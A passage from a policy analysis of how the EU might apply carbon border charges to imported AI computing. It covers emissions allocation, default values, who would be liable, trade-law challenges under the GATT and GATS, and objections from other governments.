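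The larger problem is that, even with accurate logs, a provider could reduce the emissions attributed to European customers without reducing its total emissions. Suppose it has two American sites that each use a million MWh a year. One runs on hydropower at 0.02 tonnes per MWh, and the other on gas at 0.5. European customers account for 30% of the work. If the provider spreads their requests evenly, the European share of emissions is 156,000 tonnes, worth 12.5 million euros. If it sends all of them to the hydropower site and moves American customers to the gas site, the European share drops to 12,000 tonnes, worth about 1 million euros. The two sites emit 520,000 tonnes either way. This is resource shuffling, as in California's power market, but an AI provider can do it by changing its software.

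The obvious defence is to use the average intensity of all the data centres that run the same service, regardless of which ones handled the European requests. Both routing plans would then cost 12.5 million euros. Bistline and colleagues similarly say that a provider should spread its clean-power contracts across its products in proportion to their electricity use.

Under averaging, a provider that builds a new clean site gets credit for only the European share of the improvement. Averaging also doesn't stop shuffling between companies. A firm that owns only hydropowered data centres could specialise in European customers while its rivals served everyone else from gas-powered ones.

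### What companies already report

EU rules make data-centre operators report their energy use, water use, renewable power and heat reuse. Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres*, written before the Commission published its rating scheme, reported that only about a third had submitted complete data. Small sites were mostly untracked. In shared data centres, where customers run their own servers, the operator often cannot tell what the machines are doing.

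The European Commission set out its rating scheme in September 2026, in *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The scheme would cover sites with more than 500 kilowatts of computing capacity, and Parliament and the member states had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The first labels are due in 2027 and run from A to G, like those on fridges. Mereu (2026) warns in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* that green certificates weaken the labels. The campaigners Tsougka and Warso (2025), in *From innovation to overshoot*, had already asked the EU to exclude certificates that companies use to offset emissions. The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December and plans to propose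 a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*.

All of this concerns data centres inside the EU, whose electricity already carries a carbon price. A border charge would need data on sites outside the EU, such as those in Virginia or Texas, and those data are missing.

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document each model's energy consumption, wherever the companies are based. If they have no measurements, they may estimate it from the computation involved. This could help in measuring training emissions, but an energy figure doesn't show which power stations were running or how much electricity European customers used after the model's release.

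Cloud companies give customers emissions reports. Bistline and colleagues found that Amazon's report, launched in April 2026, breaks emissions down by service and region and has outside verification, but gives no figure per token. Google's report covers each project, region and service. Microsoft's has no separate line for AI. Google is the only developer of leading models to publish a detailed figure per prompt, but the figure is a median for one app and cannot be tied to a particular customer.

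### Default values and the incentive to report

With so many gaps, a border charge on AI would depend heavily on default values at first, as the CBAM does for steel. Bistline and colleagues propose defaults for a provider about which nothing is known. They assume less efficient chips, a PUE of 1.56, average American electricity and five times as much training per token. These defaults raise the estimate for the 100,000-dollar contract from 5.5 tonnes to 19, and the charge from about 440 euros to about 1,530.

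The level of the default matters because providers can choose whether to report their own emissions. If the authority set it at the industry average, cleaner providers would submit their own data and dirtier ones would accept the average. The EU would then collect too little from the providers that didn't report, so it would need a mark-up like the one on its steel defaults. Bistline and colleagues also cite research showing that laboratory benchmarks overstate the energy use of real services by 4 to 20 times, so defaults based on public benchmarks would be high even without a mark-up.

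Default emissions values per token would go out of date as quickly as the rate of a token tax. Google says it cut the electricity used by its median prompt 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025.

A default per chip-hour would last longer. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws at most 700 watts. If the chip accounts for 80% of the server's power, the server uses 875 watt-hours for each hour the chip runs at full power. A PUE of 1.56 raises this to about 1.4 kilowatt-hours. At the average American intensity of 341 grams per kilowatt-hour, each chip-hour emits 0.47 kilograms of carbon dioxide, for a charge of just under 4 cents at 80 euros a tonne. The authority would have to add new chips as they came out, but it could use the manufacturers' power ratings.

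A large provider would have good reason to report its own data. If it had ten thousand contracts like the finance company's, together worth a billion dollars a year, reporting would save its customers about 11 million euros compared with the proposed defaults. A small provider with ten such contracts would save its customers 11,000 euros, which might not cover the cost of the audit.

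## How a border charge on imported AI services could work

Proposals for a carbon charge on imported computing are few and short. The most direct is a paragraph in Schmid and colleagues' policy recommendations, which suggests extending the CBAM to AI services. Foreign providers would face the same carbon price as European ones, which would give them a reason to buy renewable power. The paragraph doesn't specify what would trigger the charge or who would owe it. Schmid and colleagues also raise two objections to their own idea: officials would struggle to monitor a product that anyone can copy, and American electricity is so cheap that the charge would not make European computing competitive.

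In a Slow Boring essay, Matthew Yglesias suggests following an American carbon tax on data centres with penalties for American companies that use data centres in countries without a carbon price. The EU can impose a charge because companies want to sell to its customers, whereas this penalty would rely on American control over the companies themselves. Most of the largest AI companies are American, so it could cover a data centre in the Gulf that serves nobody in the United States. Yglesias gives the idea only one sentence, and it makes little sense without the domestic tax.

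Senator Wyden's withholding tax resembles the other two proposals but applies only to payments for using data centres in space. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) says only that the issue of foreign data centres on the ground "merits further consideration". Lautz and colleagues object that neither Wyden's plan nor Warner's covers data centres abroad, so both could push investment overseas. The white paper suggests that America's lead in advanced data centres and non-tax barriers may prevent some of this shift.

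The EU would still have to make the design choices before this could become a draft law. It could base most of them on the CBAM and value added tax (VAT).

### What would trigger the charge

A charge on computing needs an event that makes someone liable, as customs clearance does for steel, and a way to set the amount. The four obvious events all leave records, but none measures emissions well by itself.

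| Trigger | Existing record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Provider's usage logs | One request can use hundreds of times more electricity than another |
| Subscription | Billing records | Light and heavy users count the same, and free users don't count |
| Computing hours | Cloud invoices | A company that uses its own servers gets no invoice |
| Model licence | Contract | Leaves out the electricity for running the model |

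Suppose one subscriber sends 20 short questions a day and another works with coding agents on 20 days a month. Based on the electricity figures given earlier, the first subscriber's use adds 0.7 cents a month in carbon costs and the second's adds 1.38 euros, about 200 times as much. A flat carbon fee per subscription would overcharge the first or undercharge the second.

Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens or model access doesn't cover training done before anyone bought access, and that it encourages large customers to run their own models. A tax on purchases of computing time covers both training and inference, but a company can avoid it by building its own data centre. They note that lawmakers could close that gap by also taxing internal use, but the tax would have to be charged per unit because computing that a company supplies to itself has no market price.

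The simplest solution is to set one rule for when the charge applies and another for how much is owed. A provider would be liable when it supplied computing from servers outside the EU to a customer inside it, even if the customer paid nothing. The amount would depend on metered electricity use and the carbon intensity of that electricity, allocated by chip-hours. The charge would therefore cover free chat apps. It would also cover ordinary cloud computing, so officials would not have to decide what counts as AI.

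### Who would pay

Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already tax foreign digital services and collect the money through the seller. When an American company sells a chatbot subscription to someone in Lyon, it adds French VAT. The company can register in one EU country and file a single quarterly return there for its sales to consumers across the EU. It identifies where each customer lives from evidence such as the billing address, bank details and internet address. An AI provider that does this already has most of the records it would need to calculate the European share of its computing.

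VAT works differently for business customers. A company in Lyon that buys from an American provider declares the VAT itself and can usually deduct it on the same return, so it pays nothing. A carbon charge would have no such deduction. If customers were liable, thousands of companies would owe money on emissions that only their providers could measure. It would be better to make providers liable for sales to both consumers and businesses. If a provider refused to register, its business customers would owe the charge instead, calculated from default emissions values.

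An invoice doesn't reliably show where computing comes from. Amazon bills most European cloud customers through a company in Luxembourg, and OpenAI contracts with European users through one in Ireland. A French customer of either is formally buying from inside the EU even when the servers are in Virginia. The charge would therefore have to be based on where the servers are.

The charge is harder to apply when a service has a longer supply chain. An American photo-editing app might buy access to a model from one company, which rents servers from another, and then sell subscriptions in Germany. The server company doesn't know that the users are in Germany, and the app's owner, who does, can't measure the electricity used. The EU could adapt California's rule for imported power by charging the first company that brings the computing into the EU (here, the app's owner) and having its suppliers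 pass on verified emissions figures, as steel mills do. For small apps, the app store could pay at a default rate. EU VAT law already treats app stores as the seller in most such cases.

That leaves companies that supply themselves. If a Paris bank runs AI on its own servers in New Jersey, there is no sale of AI services. Wyden's staff faced the same problem with their receipts tax and proposed to calculate minimum receipts from a data centre's costs plus a profit margin. The minimum would apply to operators with, for example, more than 25 billion dollars of data-centre assets, and to sites that do over half their work for a customer spending at least 2 billion dollars a year. A carbon charge doesn't need estimated receipts, because the servers' metered electricity use is the same whoever owns them. But the EU would have to find out that the servers exist, so it would probably have to limit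 this part of the charge to very large companies.

### Exempting small sellers

The CBAM's 50-tonne exemption for goods covers 90% of importers, according to the European Parliament's *CBAM*. The European Commission estimates that the exemption saves those importers 1.12 billion euros a year in administrative costs, or about 6,200 euros each. At 80 euros a tonne, that equals the charge on 77 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so an importer whose goods account for less than roughly that amount would spend more on paperwork than on the charge.

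Computing has no weight, so the exemption limit would have to be set in emissions or electricity. A limit of 100 tonnes of emissions a year would correspond to about 270 MWh on the average American grid and a charge of 8,000 euros. The finance company's 100,000-dollar contract in the earlier example caused 4.4 to 5.5 tonnes of emissions. At that rate, a seller would stay exempt until its European customers spent about 2 million dollars a year.

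VAT is the wrong model here, because sellers outside the EU owe it on digital sales to consumers, with no minimum threshold. The CBAM may be moving slightly toward this approach. The December deal would cover distance sales of listed goods of any value from July 2028, according to AtmoGreen Studio's *CBAM*.

A separate limit for each seller would encourage large providers to sell through hundreds of small resellers. Wyden's plan guards against a similar workaround by exempting small local operators only if they don't sell to a hyperscaler (a giant cloud company). The EU could count all sales that rely on the same provider's servers towards a single limit.

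### Deducting a carbon price paid abroad

The CBAM's deduction for carbon prices paid abroad is harder to apply to computing, because the power station's operator usually pays the carbon price and the data centre's electricity bill doesn't show it separately.

Suppose a foreign data centre uses 10,000 MWh for European customers. Its grid emits 0.2 tonnes per MWh on average, gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes per MWh set the power price, and the host country charges power stations 50 euros per tonne. The EU charge before any deduction is 160,000 euros. Power stations paid their government 100,000 euros for the emissions. But the carbon price raised the price of every MWh by 20 euros, so the data centre paid an extra 200,000 euros for its electricity.

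The provider would want to deduct the 200,000 euros and owe nothing. Under the CBAM's approach, it could deduct only the 100,000 that the government collected and would owe 60,000. The CBAM's approach is better, even though it would bring the data centre's total carbon cost to 260,000 euros. That is less than the 320,000 that a European data centre on an identical grid would pay with allowances at 80 euros.

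Deductions would be easier to prove for Korean data centres with their own carbon-pricing obligations, because they have records of the allowances they bought. Power stations in China get most of their allowances free, so providers there could deduct very little. Virginia's flat tax on data centres' electricity would probably earn no deduction, because it isn't an explicit carbon price.

### Computing that Europe exports

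If the EU modelled the charge fully on VAT, it would also refund the carbon cost of computing that European data centres sell outside the EU. Companies charge no VAT on exports and reclaim the VAT on what they bought to make them. A 100 MW data centre in Frankfurt that pays 35 to 70 million euros a year in carbon costs and sells a fifth of its computing outside the EU would get back 7 to 14 million euros a year.

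Without an export rebate, foreign customers can avoid Europe's carbon price by buying computing elsewhere. But the CBAM gives no rebate to exporters of steel or cement, partly because a rebate might break trade law, and the evidence of leakage is weaker for computing than for those industries. To set a rebate, the EU would also have to estimate how much of the electricity price is carbon cost. Refunding that cost in full would remove the data centre's reason to use less power, so the EU would need to pay a fixed sum per chip-hour instead.

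Large providers could get much of the benefit of an export rebate without one. Suppose a company's European sites use a million MWh a year, half of it for customers outside Europe, while its European customers use another 700,000 MWh at American sites. It owes the border charge on 700,000 MWh, which is 20.7 million euros at the average American carbon intensity and 80 euros a tonne. If it moves the non-European customers' work to the American sites, its European sites can take over 500,000 MWh of the European customers' work in exchange. The charge falls to 5.9 million euros, though every site uses as much electricity as before. A formal rebate would mainly help smaller European firms that have no foreign sites to swap with, which is an argument for it, but not a strong enough one to include it from the start.

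### Applying the EU's three tests

The December deal's three tests cover carbon cost, import share and total emissions. Lawmakers designed them for goods made largely of steel and aluminium, but the tests still give a rough idea of how AI compares.

If an allowance costs 80 euros and American power costs 85 dollars per MWh, the charge at the average American grid intensity of 0.369 tonnes per MWh comes to about 30 dollars per MWh, or 35% of the power price. This treats a euro as equal to a dollar, which slightly understates the charge when the euro is worth more.

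That would add 2.1% to the cost of developing GPT-4, where energy was about 6% of the total, and 1.4% to the cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, where it was 4%. The carbon price would have to reach about 200 euros a tonne before GPT-4 passed the 5% test. At today's price, training GPT-4 entirely on coal power, which emits 0.9 tonnes per MWh, would raise the added cost to 4.8%.

Those models are several years old, and rented computing has different costs. Rental prices include profit and change quickly, so it is safer to start from what an AI data centre costs to build. Building a 100 MW site costs 800 million to 1 billion dollars a year when spread evenly over five years without interest. Electricity at full load all year adds 74 million, and the carbon charge adds 26 million, which is 2.4% to 2.9% of the total. Including wages, maintenance and interest would lower that share further. The share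 would reach 5% at a carbon price of between 140 and 175 euros a tonne, which overlaps with the 120 to 160 euros that forecasters have predicted for EU allowances.

Ordinary data centres come closer to passing the test, because electricity can be as much as a third of the total cost of owning one in Europe. Schmid and colleagues estimated that power cost 2.7 times as much in Germany as in the United States in 2022. At that ratio, and if everything else costs the same, electricity would be at most 16% of the cost of an equivalent American data centre. The charge would then be up to 5.2% of the total, just enough to pass. AI computing fails the test because its chips are so expensive.

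| Test | Leading AI model | Rented AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon at least 5% of cost | Fails, at about 2% | Fails, at 2.4% to 2.9% |
| Imports at least 10% of EU market | Very likely passes, but no official data | Probably passes, but no official data |
| At least 150,000 tonnes of emissions | Passes if all models count together | Passes |

The import test can't be done properly, because no statistical office records how much of Europeans' AI use runs on servers outside the EU. Trade figures record payments between companies, so they miss free services and can count a sale from Ireland as European computing even if the servers are elsewhere. Leading models would almost certainly pass, since most of those that Europeans use come from the United States. Rented computing would fail only if European servers did more than nine-tenths of the work that European customers buy.

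The emissions threshold of 150,000 tonnes is easy to reach. On the average American grid, it corresponds to about 406,000 MWh, which a site drawing a steady 46 MW uses in a year. A three-month training run at 100 MW would account for only 81,000 tonnes, but the Commission's original proposal applied the threshold to a whole sector.

Computing fails the cost test, which fits the evidence that carbon prices have rarely driven data centres abroad. But the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes the CBAM as a way to promote decarbonisation worldwide as well as prevent leakage. Lawmakers who cared mainly about worldwide decarbonisation could add computing without applying these tests, just as electricity was on the original list before the tests existed.

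Border charges on imported AI services would raise little money. If Europeans used 10 TWh a year of computing in American data centres, the charges would bring in about 295 million euros a year. The European Commission expected border charges on its original list of about 180 extra steel and aluminium products to raise 580 million euros a year by 2030.

### The gap in electricity prices

Schmid and colleagues doubt that a border charge would bring data processing back to Europe, because American electricity costs a third to a half as much. The calculations in the table support their view, based on an assumed price of 150 euros per MWh for a European data centre and a border charge rounded to 30 euros.

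| Euros per MWh | American power at half the price | American power at a third of the price |
|---|---|---|
| American price | 75 | 50 |
| American price with the charge | 105 | 80 |
| Gap that remains | 45 | 70 |

To close the gap completely, the EU would have to charge American computing about 200 euros a tonne in the first case and 270 in the second, while its own power stations paid 80. Raising the carbon price for everyone would widen the gap. Kosch and colleagues estimate that each extra euro a tonne adds 0.5 to 1 euro per MWh to European power prices. It would add only 0.37 euros per MWh to a charge based on average American emissions.

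The owner of a European data centre would still have higher power costs than an American competitor after the charge. At a 100 MW site, a gap of 45 euros per MWh comes to 39 million euros a year. Europe's carbon price may account for some of this gap, because it adds 40 to 80 euros to the cost of a European MWh, while the border charge adds only 30 to an American one. The rest has other causes, such as cheaper American gas.

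A border charge can make buyers pay for emissions even if imported computing remains cheaper. If a tonne of emissions does 80 euros of damage, the right charge is 80 euros, however cheap the electricity is. If computing in Texas is still cheaper after buyers have paid for the carbon, it makes sense to do it there. A higher charge would be a tariff to protect European data centres, and European customers would pay for it.

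The charge may do little to persuade American providers to buy cleaner power. A provider that replaced average grid power with new wind power would save 30 euros per MWh on computing for Europeans. But if Europeans accounted for a fifth of its work, and the EU averaged emissions across all its sites to stop it from just assigning European customers to the cleanest ones, it would save only 6 euros for each MWh of grid power it replaced. That could tip a close decision, but it would seldom be enough to pay for a wind farm.

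### Clean-power conditions in public contracts

Governments could instead require companies that sell them AI services to run those services on clean power, disclose the electricity use and accept an audit. This approach needs no new tax, and the provider agrees to the terms when it signs the contract. Similarly, the environmental campaign group ECOS (2025) wants public funding and incentives for data centres to go only to companies that can show environmental and social progress.

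Purchases by public bodies are worth roughly a seventh of the EU's economy. If public bodies bought the same share of imported AI, the conditions would cover about 1.4 of the 10 TWh in the example above. A provider could also meet the conditions by serving governments from its existing hydropowered site. To prevent that, contracts would need rules on new plants and hourly matching like those in the Clean Cloud Act. Schmid and colleagues recommend making data centres buy additional renewable electricity, backed by guarantees of origin, the EU's green power certificates, but old dams can also receive these certificates.

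Procurement is still the easiest place to begin. It would also produce verified data on real services, which the EU lacks and would need to set sensible default values for a charge.

### Efficiency standards for market access

The EU could ban the sale of AI services that fall below a minimum energy-efficiency standard. It already sets efficiency rules for servers sold in Europe, and the AI Act applies to models offered there wherever the developer trained them. The EU could use the planned rating scheme for data centres to measure efficiency if it extended the scheme to foreign sites.

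However, an efficient data centre can have high emissions. A site with a PUE of 1.1 that runs on coal power emits 0.99 tonnes for each MWh its computers use. A less efficient one, with a PUE of 1.5, emits 0.55 tonnes on the average American grid. A standard that set a maximum PUE of 1.2 would admit the first and exclude the second.

A limit on emissions per chip-hour would deal with that, but it would need the same measurements as a carbon charge and would be harsher. A provider just over the limit would lose the whole European market, while one just under it would have no reason to cut its emissions further. With a charge, both would pay for what they emit. Schmid and colleagues also note that data-centre companies often exceed existing efficiency requirements, so a modest standard would change little.

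### An agreement among the main computing countries

Most of the world's computing is in the United States, Europe and China, so an agreement among three governments could cover most of it. In *Next Steps for the EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, Næss-Schmidt (2026) recommends minimum carbon prices and using the G7's Climate Club to agree on how to measure emissions. Schmid and colleagues also favour climate clubs. For computing, countries could start with a minimum carbon price on the power that data centres use. At 30 euros a tonne, a 100 MW site on the average American grid would pay 9.7 million euros a year.

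Each government would keep the money it collected, and nobody would have to trace a chat in Lyon to a server in Virginia. Companies would also gain less by moving from one member country to another, which Faivre and Cen see as the main benefit of coordinated taxes. The price would have to apply to every tonne, because otherwise China could join and keep giving its power stations free allowances. The Commission's December 2025 proposal could provide a legal starting point, because it would let the EU make agreements with other countries on how the CBAM accounts for their carbon prices.

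The politics are much less promising. China is outside the G7, and the United States opposes a compulsory carbon price on shipping. Bloomberg's *Europe to Bolster Carbon Border Levy Criticized by US and China* (2025) reports that both have criticised the CBAM. A border charge on computing could in theory push the United States towards an agreement, since an American carbon price would keep the revenue at home. But 295 million euros a year is a weak incentive for the United States, where Wyden's staff estimate that the largest cloud companies are spending about 700 billion dollars on data centres in 2026.

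## Trade law and the reactions of other governments

No World Trade Organization (WTO) panel has yet ruled on a carbon charge on imports. In September 2026, WTO members set up the first panel to examine one, after Russia complained about the CBAM. That case depends mainly on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which contains the WTO's rules for goods. A charge on imported computing would probably fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) instead. The GATS sets no limit on import duties, but its environmental exceptions are narrower than the GATT's.

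### The rules for steel and other goods

The WTO's most-favoured-nation rule bars a member from charging more for one country's goods than for like goods from another, and its national treatment rule bars a member from taxing imports more heavily than like domestic products. Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, notes that members also promise a maximum tariff for each product. The EU promised zero on many steel products in the 1990s, so if the CBAM counted as a customs duty, even a one-euro charge on those products would exceed the limit.

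The GATT lets a government that taxes a product at home collect an equivalent charge on imports of that product, or on imports made from a taxed material. This is why France can add VAT to an imported radiator. Only indirect taxes, which fall on products, qualify, so a country can't add its taxes on wages or profits to imports.

A GATT working party confirmed this distinction in 1970 but could not agree on how to treat taxes on energy and other things used up in production. A carbon price raises the same unresolved question, because the carbon dioxide is released during production and does not become part of the product. The most helpful precedent for the EU is from 1987, when a GATT panel let the United States tax imported substances made from chemicals it taxed at home. However, those chemicals were raw materials of the imported products.

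### Whether an emissions trading cost counts as a tax

Supporters of border adjustments argue that an allowance works like an indirect tax. A steelmaker must surrender one for each tonne it emits, governments auction them and keep the money, and the cost ends up in the price of steel. Opponents reply that no government sets the price, that firms can sell spare allowances at a profit, and that many firms get them free. The EU's own court used similar arguments in its 2011 aviation ruling to distinguish the ETS from a fuel tax. Russia could cite that ruling, though a WTO panel wouldn't have to follow it.

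The EU can also argue that the CBAM extends a domestic regulation to imports, since the GATT allows governments to enforce such regulations at the border. This argument is harder to make because importers become liable when a good clears customs. In a 2008 case about Chinese charges on car parts, the WTO's Appellate Body distinguished charges that arise because a good enters the country from charges that depend on what happens to it afterwards, and the CBAM looks more like the first kind.

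Even if the EU won this argument, it might still need an environmental exception. Panels decide whether products are "like" mainly by comparing their physical properties, uses, tariff classification and buyers' preferences. Steel coil from a blast furnace and steel coil from melted scrap would probably count as like products, so a higher charge on the first could discriminate against countries that rely on blast furnaces.

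### The environmental exceptions

The GATT excuses measures "necessary" to protect human, animal or plant life or health. It also excuses measures "relating to" the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, if the government also restricts its own producers or consumers. The second exception suits the CBAM well, because a 1996 ruling accepted clean air as such a resource and the ETS restricts European emitters. Under either exception, the measure must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or be a disguised restriction on trade.

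For example, the United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the purpose but ruled against the ban, partly because the United States had required other countries to copy its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes and kept negotiating with the others. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

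By that standard, the CBAM's use of verified data from individual mills helps the EU's case, since a clean mill in a coal-heavy country can prove its emissions are low. The EU's refusal to give credit for regulations that cut emissions without setting a carbon price is harder to defend.

### How the rules for services differ

| | Goods (GATT) | Services (GATS) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment among trading partners | All goods | All services, apart from exemptions a country has listed |
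| Equal treatment with domestic suppliers | All goods | Only services a country has listed, on the conditions it set |
| Limit on import duties | A maximum for each listed product | None |
| Adjustment for indirect taxes | Explicitly allowed | No equivalent rule |
| Exception for life and health | Yes | Yes |
| Exception for exhaustible natural resources | Yes | No |

If a country has not listed a service, it can tax foreign suppliers of that service more heavily than domestic ones. The EU cannot do this for most computing, because its list covers computer services, including data processing, with no limits on supply from abroad. An AI company might still have to argue over which category its product belongs in, because the classification dates from 1991. A panel could treat a chatbot as data processing but a video generator as an audiovisual service, for which the EU made no commitment.

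The missing exception is a bigger problem for the EU. It would have to show that a charge on services is necessary to protect life or health, whereas a charge on goods would only have to relate to conserving a natural resource. A panel would weigh how much the services charge contributes to protecting life or health against how much it restricts trade, then consider whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. In 1994 ministers asked a committee to examine whether the services exceptions needed changing to protect the environment, but members have never changed them.

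### Testing a charge on imported AI services

Suppose the EU adopted the design described earlier and charged 80 euros a tonne for emissions from servers outside the EU that serve customers inside it.

Under the GATS, a service comes from the country it is supplied from, so a charge based on server location treats services differently because of their origin. Panels may presume that two services are like if origin is the only difference between them. The EU could reply that the real difference is carbon, and that some corporate customers pay extra for computing on clean power. But a panel would probably still find that the two are like services, because most users can't tell whether an answer came from a data centre running on coal or one running on hydropower, and the answer is equally useful to them.

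The EU would then have to show that the charge does not put foreign suppliers at a disadvantage. It has a good argument, because the charge would add about 30 euros per MWh on the average American grid, less than the 40 to 80 euros that carbon pricing adds in Europe. But European data centres pay for carbon through their electricity bills, so the EU would have to prove how much of each bill is carbon cost.

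Refunds could defeat this argument. If Germany persuaded the Commission to refund 75% of data centres' carbon costs, a German site whose power price included 58 euros of carbon cost per MWh would pay about 15 euros after the refund. Its American competitor would pay twice as much. Default values raise a similar problem. The defaults that Bistline and colleagues propose would more than triple the charge on the finance company's contract, and European providers would face no such penalty for missing data.

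Other countries could also complain that the charge treats them unequally. Schmid and colleagues' estimates imply that Indian power emits about 0.7 tonnes per MWh, so an Indian provider would pay about 57 euros per MWh, nearly twice as much as an American one. The EU would answer that it charges every tonne at the same rate.

If a panel found discrimination, the EU would have to justify the charge under the exception for measures that protect life and health. The aim qualifies because climate change threatens lives. But the EU would struggle to prove that the charge contributes enough to that aim, because there is little evidence of leakage and the charge gives providers only a weak incentive to buy cleaner power. The EU's best precedent is a 2007 ruling on Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, in which the Appellate Body acknowledged that the results of climate measures may take time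 to appear.

Finally, the EU would have to apply the charge consistently. The United States lost part of a case over online gambling in 2005 because it had not shown that its ban on remote betting applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. The EU would face the same objection if it charged foreign data centres in full while sparing its own.

A well-designed charge would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge under trade law, mainly because European data centres already pay for carbon. If that argument failed, the EU's legal position would be weaker than it is on steel.

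### The moratorium on electronic transmissions

From 1998, WTO members repeatedly promised not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. The promise expired on 30 March 2026, after members failed to renew it at a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The US trade representative's office says in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that 164 members had agreed to extend the promise until the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. The promise had still not been renewed in October, when a meeting of the WTO's General Council ended without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

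It is unclear whether the moratorium would have covered a carbon charge. PwC includes cloud services among the transmissions the moratorium protected, but the World Trade Institute (2026) notes that only some interpretations of "transmissions" include digital content as well as the means of sending it. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) defines customs duties as tariffs and other customs-related charges. Governments collected VAT on foreign online services throughout the moratorium without breaking it.

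A carbon charge based on metered electricity and collected through a tax return looks more like VAT than a customs duty. The strongest objection is that VAT applies to French and American sellers alike, while the carbon charge would apply only to servers outside the EU. To answer this, the EU would again have to point to the carbon cost included in European power prices.

The moratorium's expiry doesn't leave the EU free to impose duties on computing, because the EU has made the same promise to some of its trading partners. Its trade agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom ban customs duties on electronic transmissions. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU and the United States said they would not impose such duties.

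Some WTO members have negotiated their own e-commerce agreement, which includes a similar ban. It had 67 members by July 2026, but the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan question its status in the WTO, as the Trade β Blog reported in *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting the agreement for deposit, and the EU defended her (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026).

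### Russia's complaint

Russia began its case on 19 May 2025 by requesting consultations with the EU. It challenged the CBAM's reporting duties, emissions calculation method, default values and verification rules, among other things, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns*. S&P Global quotes Russia's claim that the EU created these measures "under the pretext of climate policy."

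The EU refused to hold consultations and blocked Russia's first request for a panel in July 2026. A government can block a panel request only once, and WTO members set up the panel on 25 September. The EU argues that Russia cannot expect better access to the EU market under WTO rules while waging war on Ukraine. It will take part in the case but deal only with the panel, not Russia, according to EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026).

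Russia also claims that free allocation is an illegal export subsidy. Garg explains that an industry qualifies as at risk of carbon leakage if its trade intensity multiplied by its emissions intensity exceeds 0.2. Trade intensity is imports plus exports, divided by market size (European producers' sales plus imports).

Suppose an industry has sales of 100 billion euros, including 30 billion of exports, and competes with 20 billion of imports. Its trade intensity is 50 divided by 120, or 0.42. If it emits 0.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro of value added, it scores 0.25 and qualifies. If it sold all its output in Europe, its score would fall to 0.10 and it would not qualify.

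That supports Russia's claim that eligibility partly depends on exports. But an industry with the same sales and emissions would score 0.225 and qualify if it had no exports and 60 billion euros of imports. Once an industry is eligible, a plant receives no more allowances for a tonne of steel it exports than for one it sells at home. WTO rules ban subsidies that are conditional on exporting, not every subsidy that exporters receive, so the EU seems to have the better argument.

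Russia might gain little from winning the dispute. In its *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), the EU says it has effectively suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its own security. The losing side could also appeal, but the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. In September 2026 the United States blocked the start of new appointments for the 100th time (Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). The EU belongs to a substitute appeal system, but Russia does not, so an appeal could leave the panel's ruling without legal force.

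The ruling would still matter to other governments. Eighteen of them reserved the right to take part as third parties, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026). Third parties can give the panel their views without making claims of their own.

### China, India and South Africa

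Triplicane and colleagues counted 830 statements and proposals on border carbon adjustments at the WTO between October 2020 and December 2025. China made 51, India 44 and South Africa 14. The most common concern every year was whether the measures comply with WTO rules. Concerns about developing countries rose from 11 in 2021 to 21 in 2025.

The three countries object in somewhat different ways. Triplicane and colleagues found that India mainly raised concerns about the CBAM, while China combined its concerns with calls for cooperation. China has asked for a systematic WTO review of carbon standards, and in January 2026 its commerce ministry criticized the high default values for Chinese goods. South Africa, which generates most of its electricity from coal, said in 2024 that it was considering a WTO complaint.

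All three appeal to a principle in the 1992 UN climate convention, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries should do more to cut emissions because they caused more of the past emissions and have more money. India objects that the CBAM applies a carbon price set for Europe to Indian steel. The importer pays the same charge for a tonne of emissions from an Indian mill as for a tonne from an American one, after any deduction for a carbon price paid in the country of origin.

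The usual reply is that the CBAM charges companies for their products and leaves each country free to choose its own climate target. Exempting Indian steel because India is poorer could also break the rule on equal treatment among trading partners. Neither point justifies Europe keeping the money. Returning some of it to poorer exporting countries, as the Australian review suggested, would address the objection without removing the incentive to cut emissions.

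Under its trade agreement with India, the EU must give India any flexibility in applying the CBAM that it gives another country, on terms no less favourable. At the COP30 climate summit in Brazil in 2025, governments agreed to hold talks on trade over the next three rounds of UN climate meetings. They also restated that climate measures should not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised restrictions on trade.

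Differentiated responsibility would be a weaker objection to a charge on computing, because most leading AI models that Europeans use come from American companies. The EU would lose little by exempting providers in the poorest countries, as long as large companies couldn't use those providers to resell computing from elsewhere.

### Making a charge easier to defend

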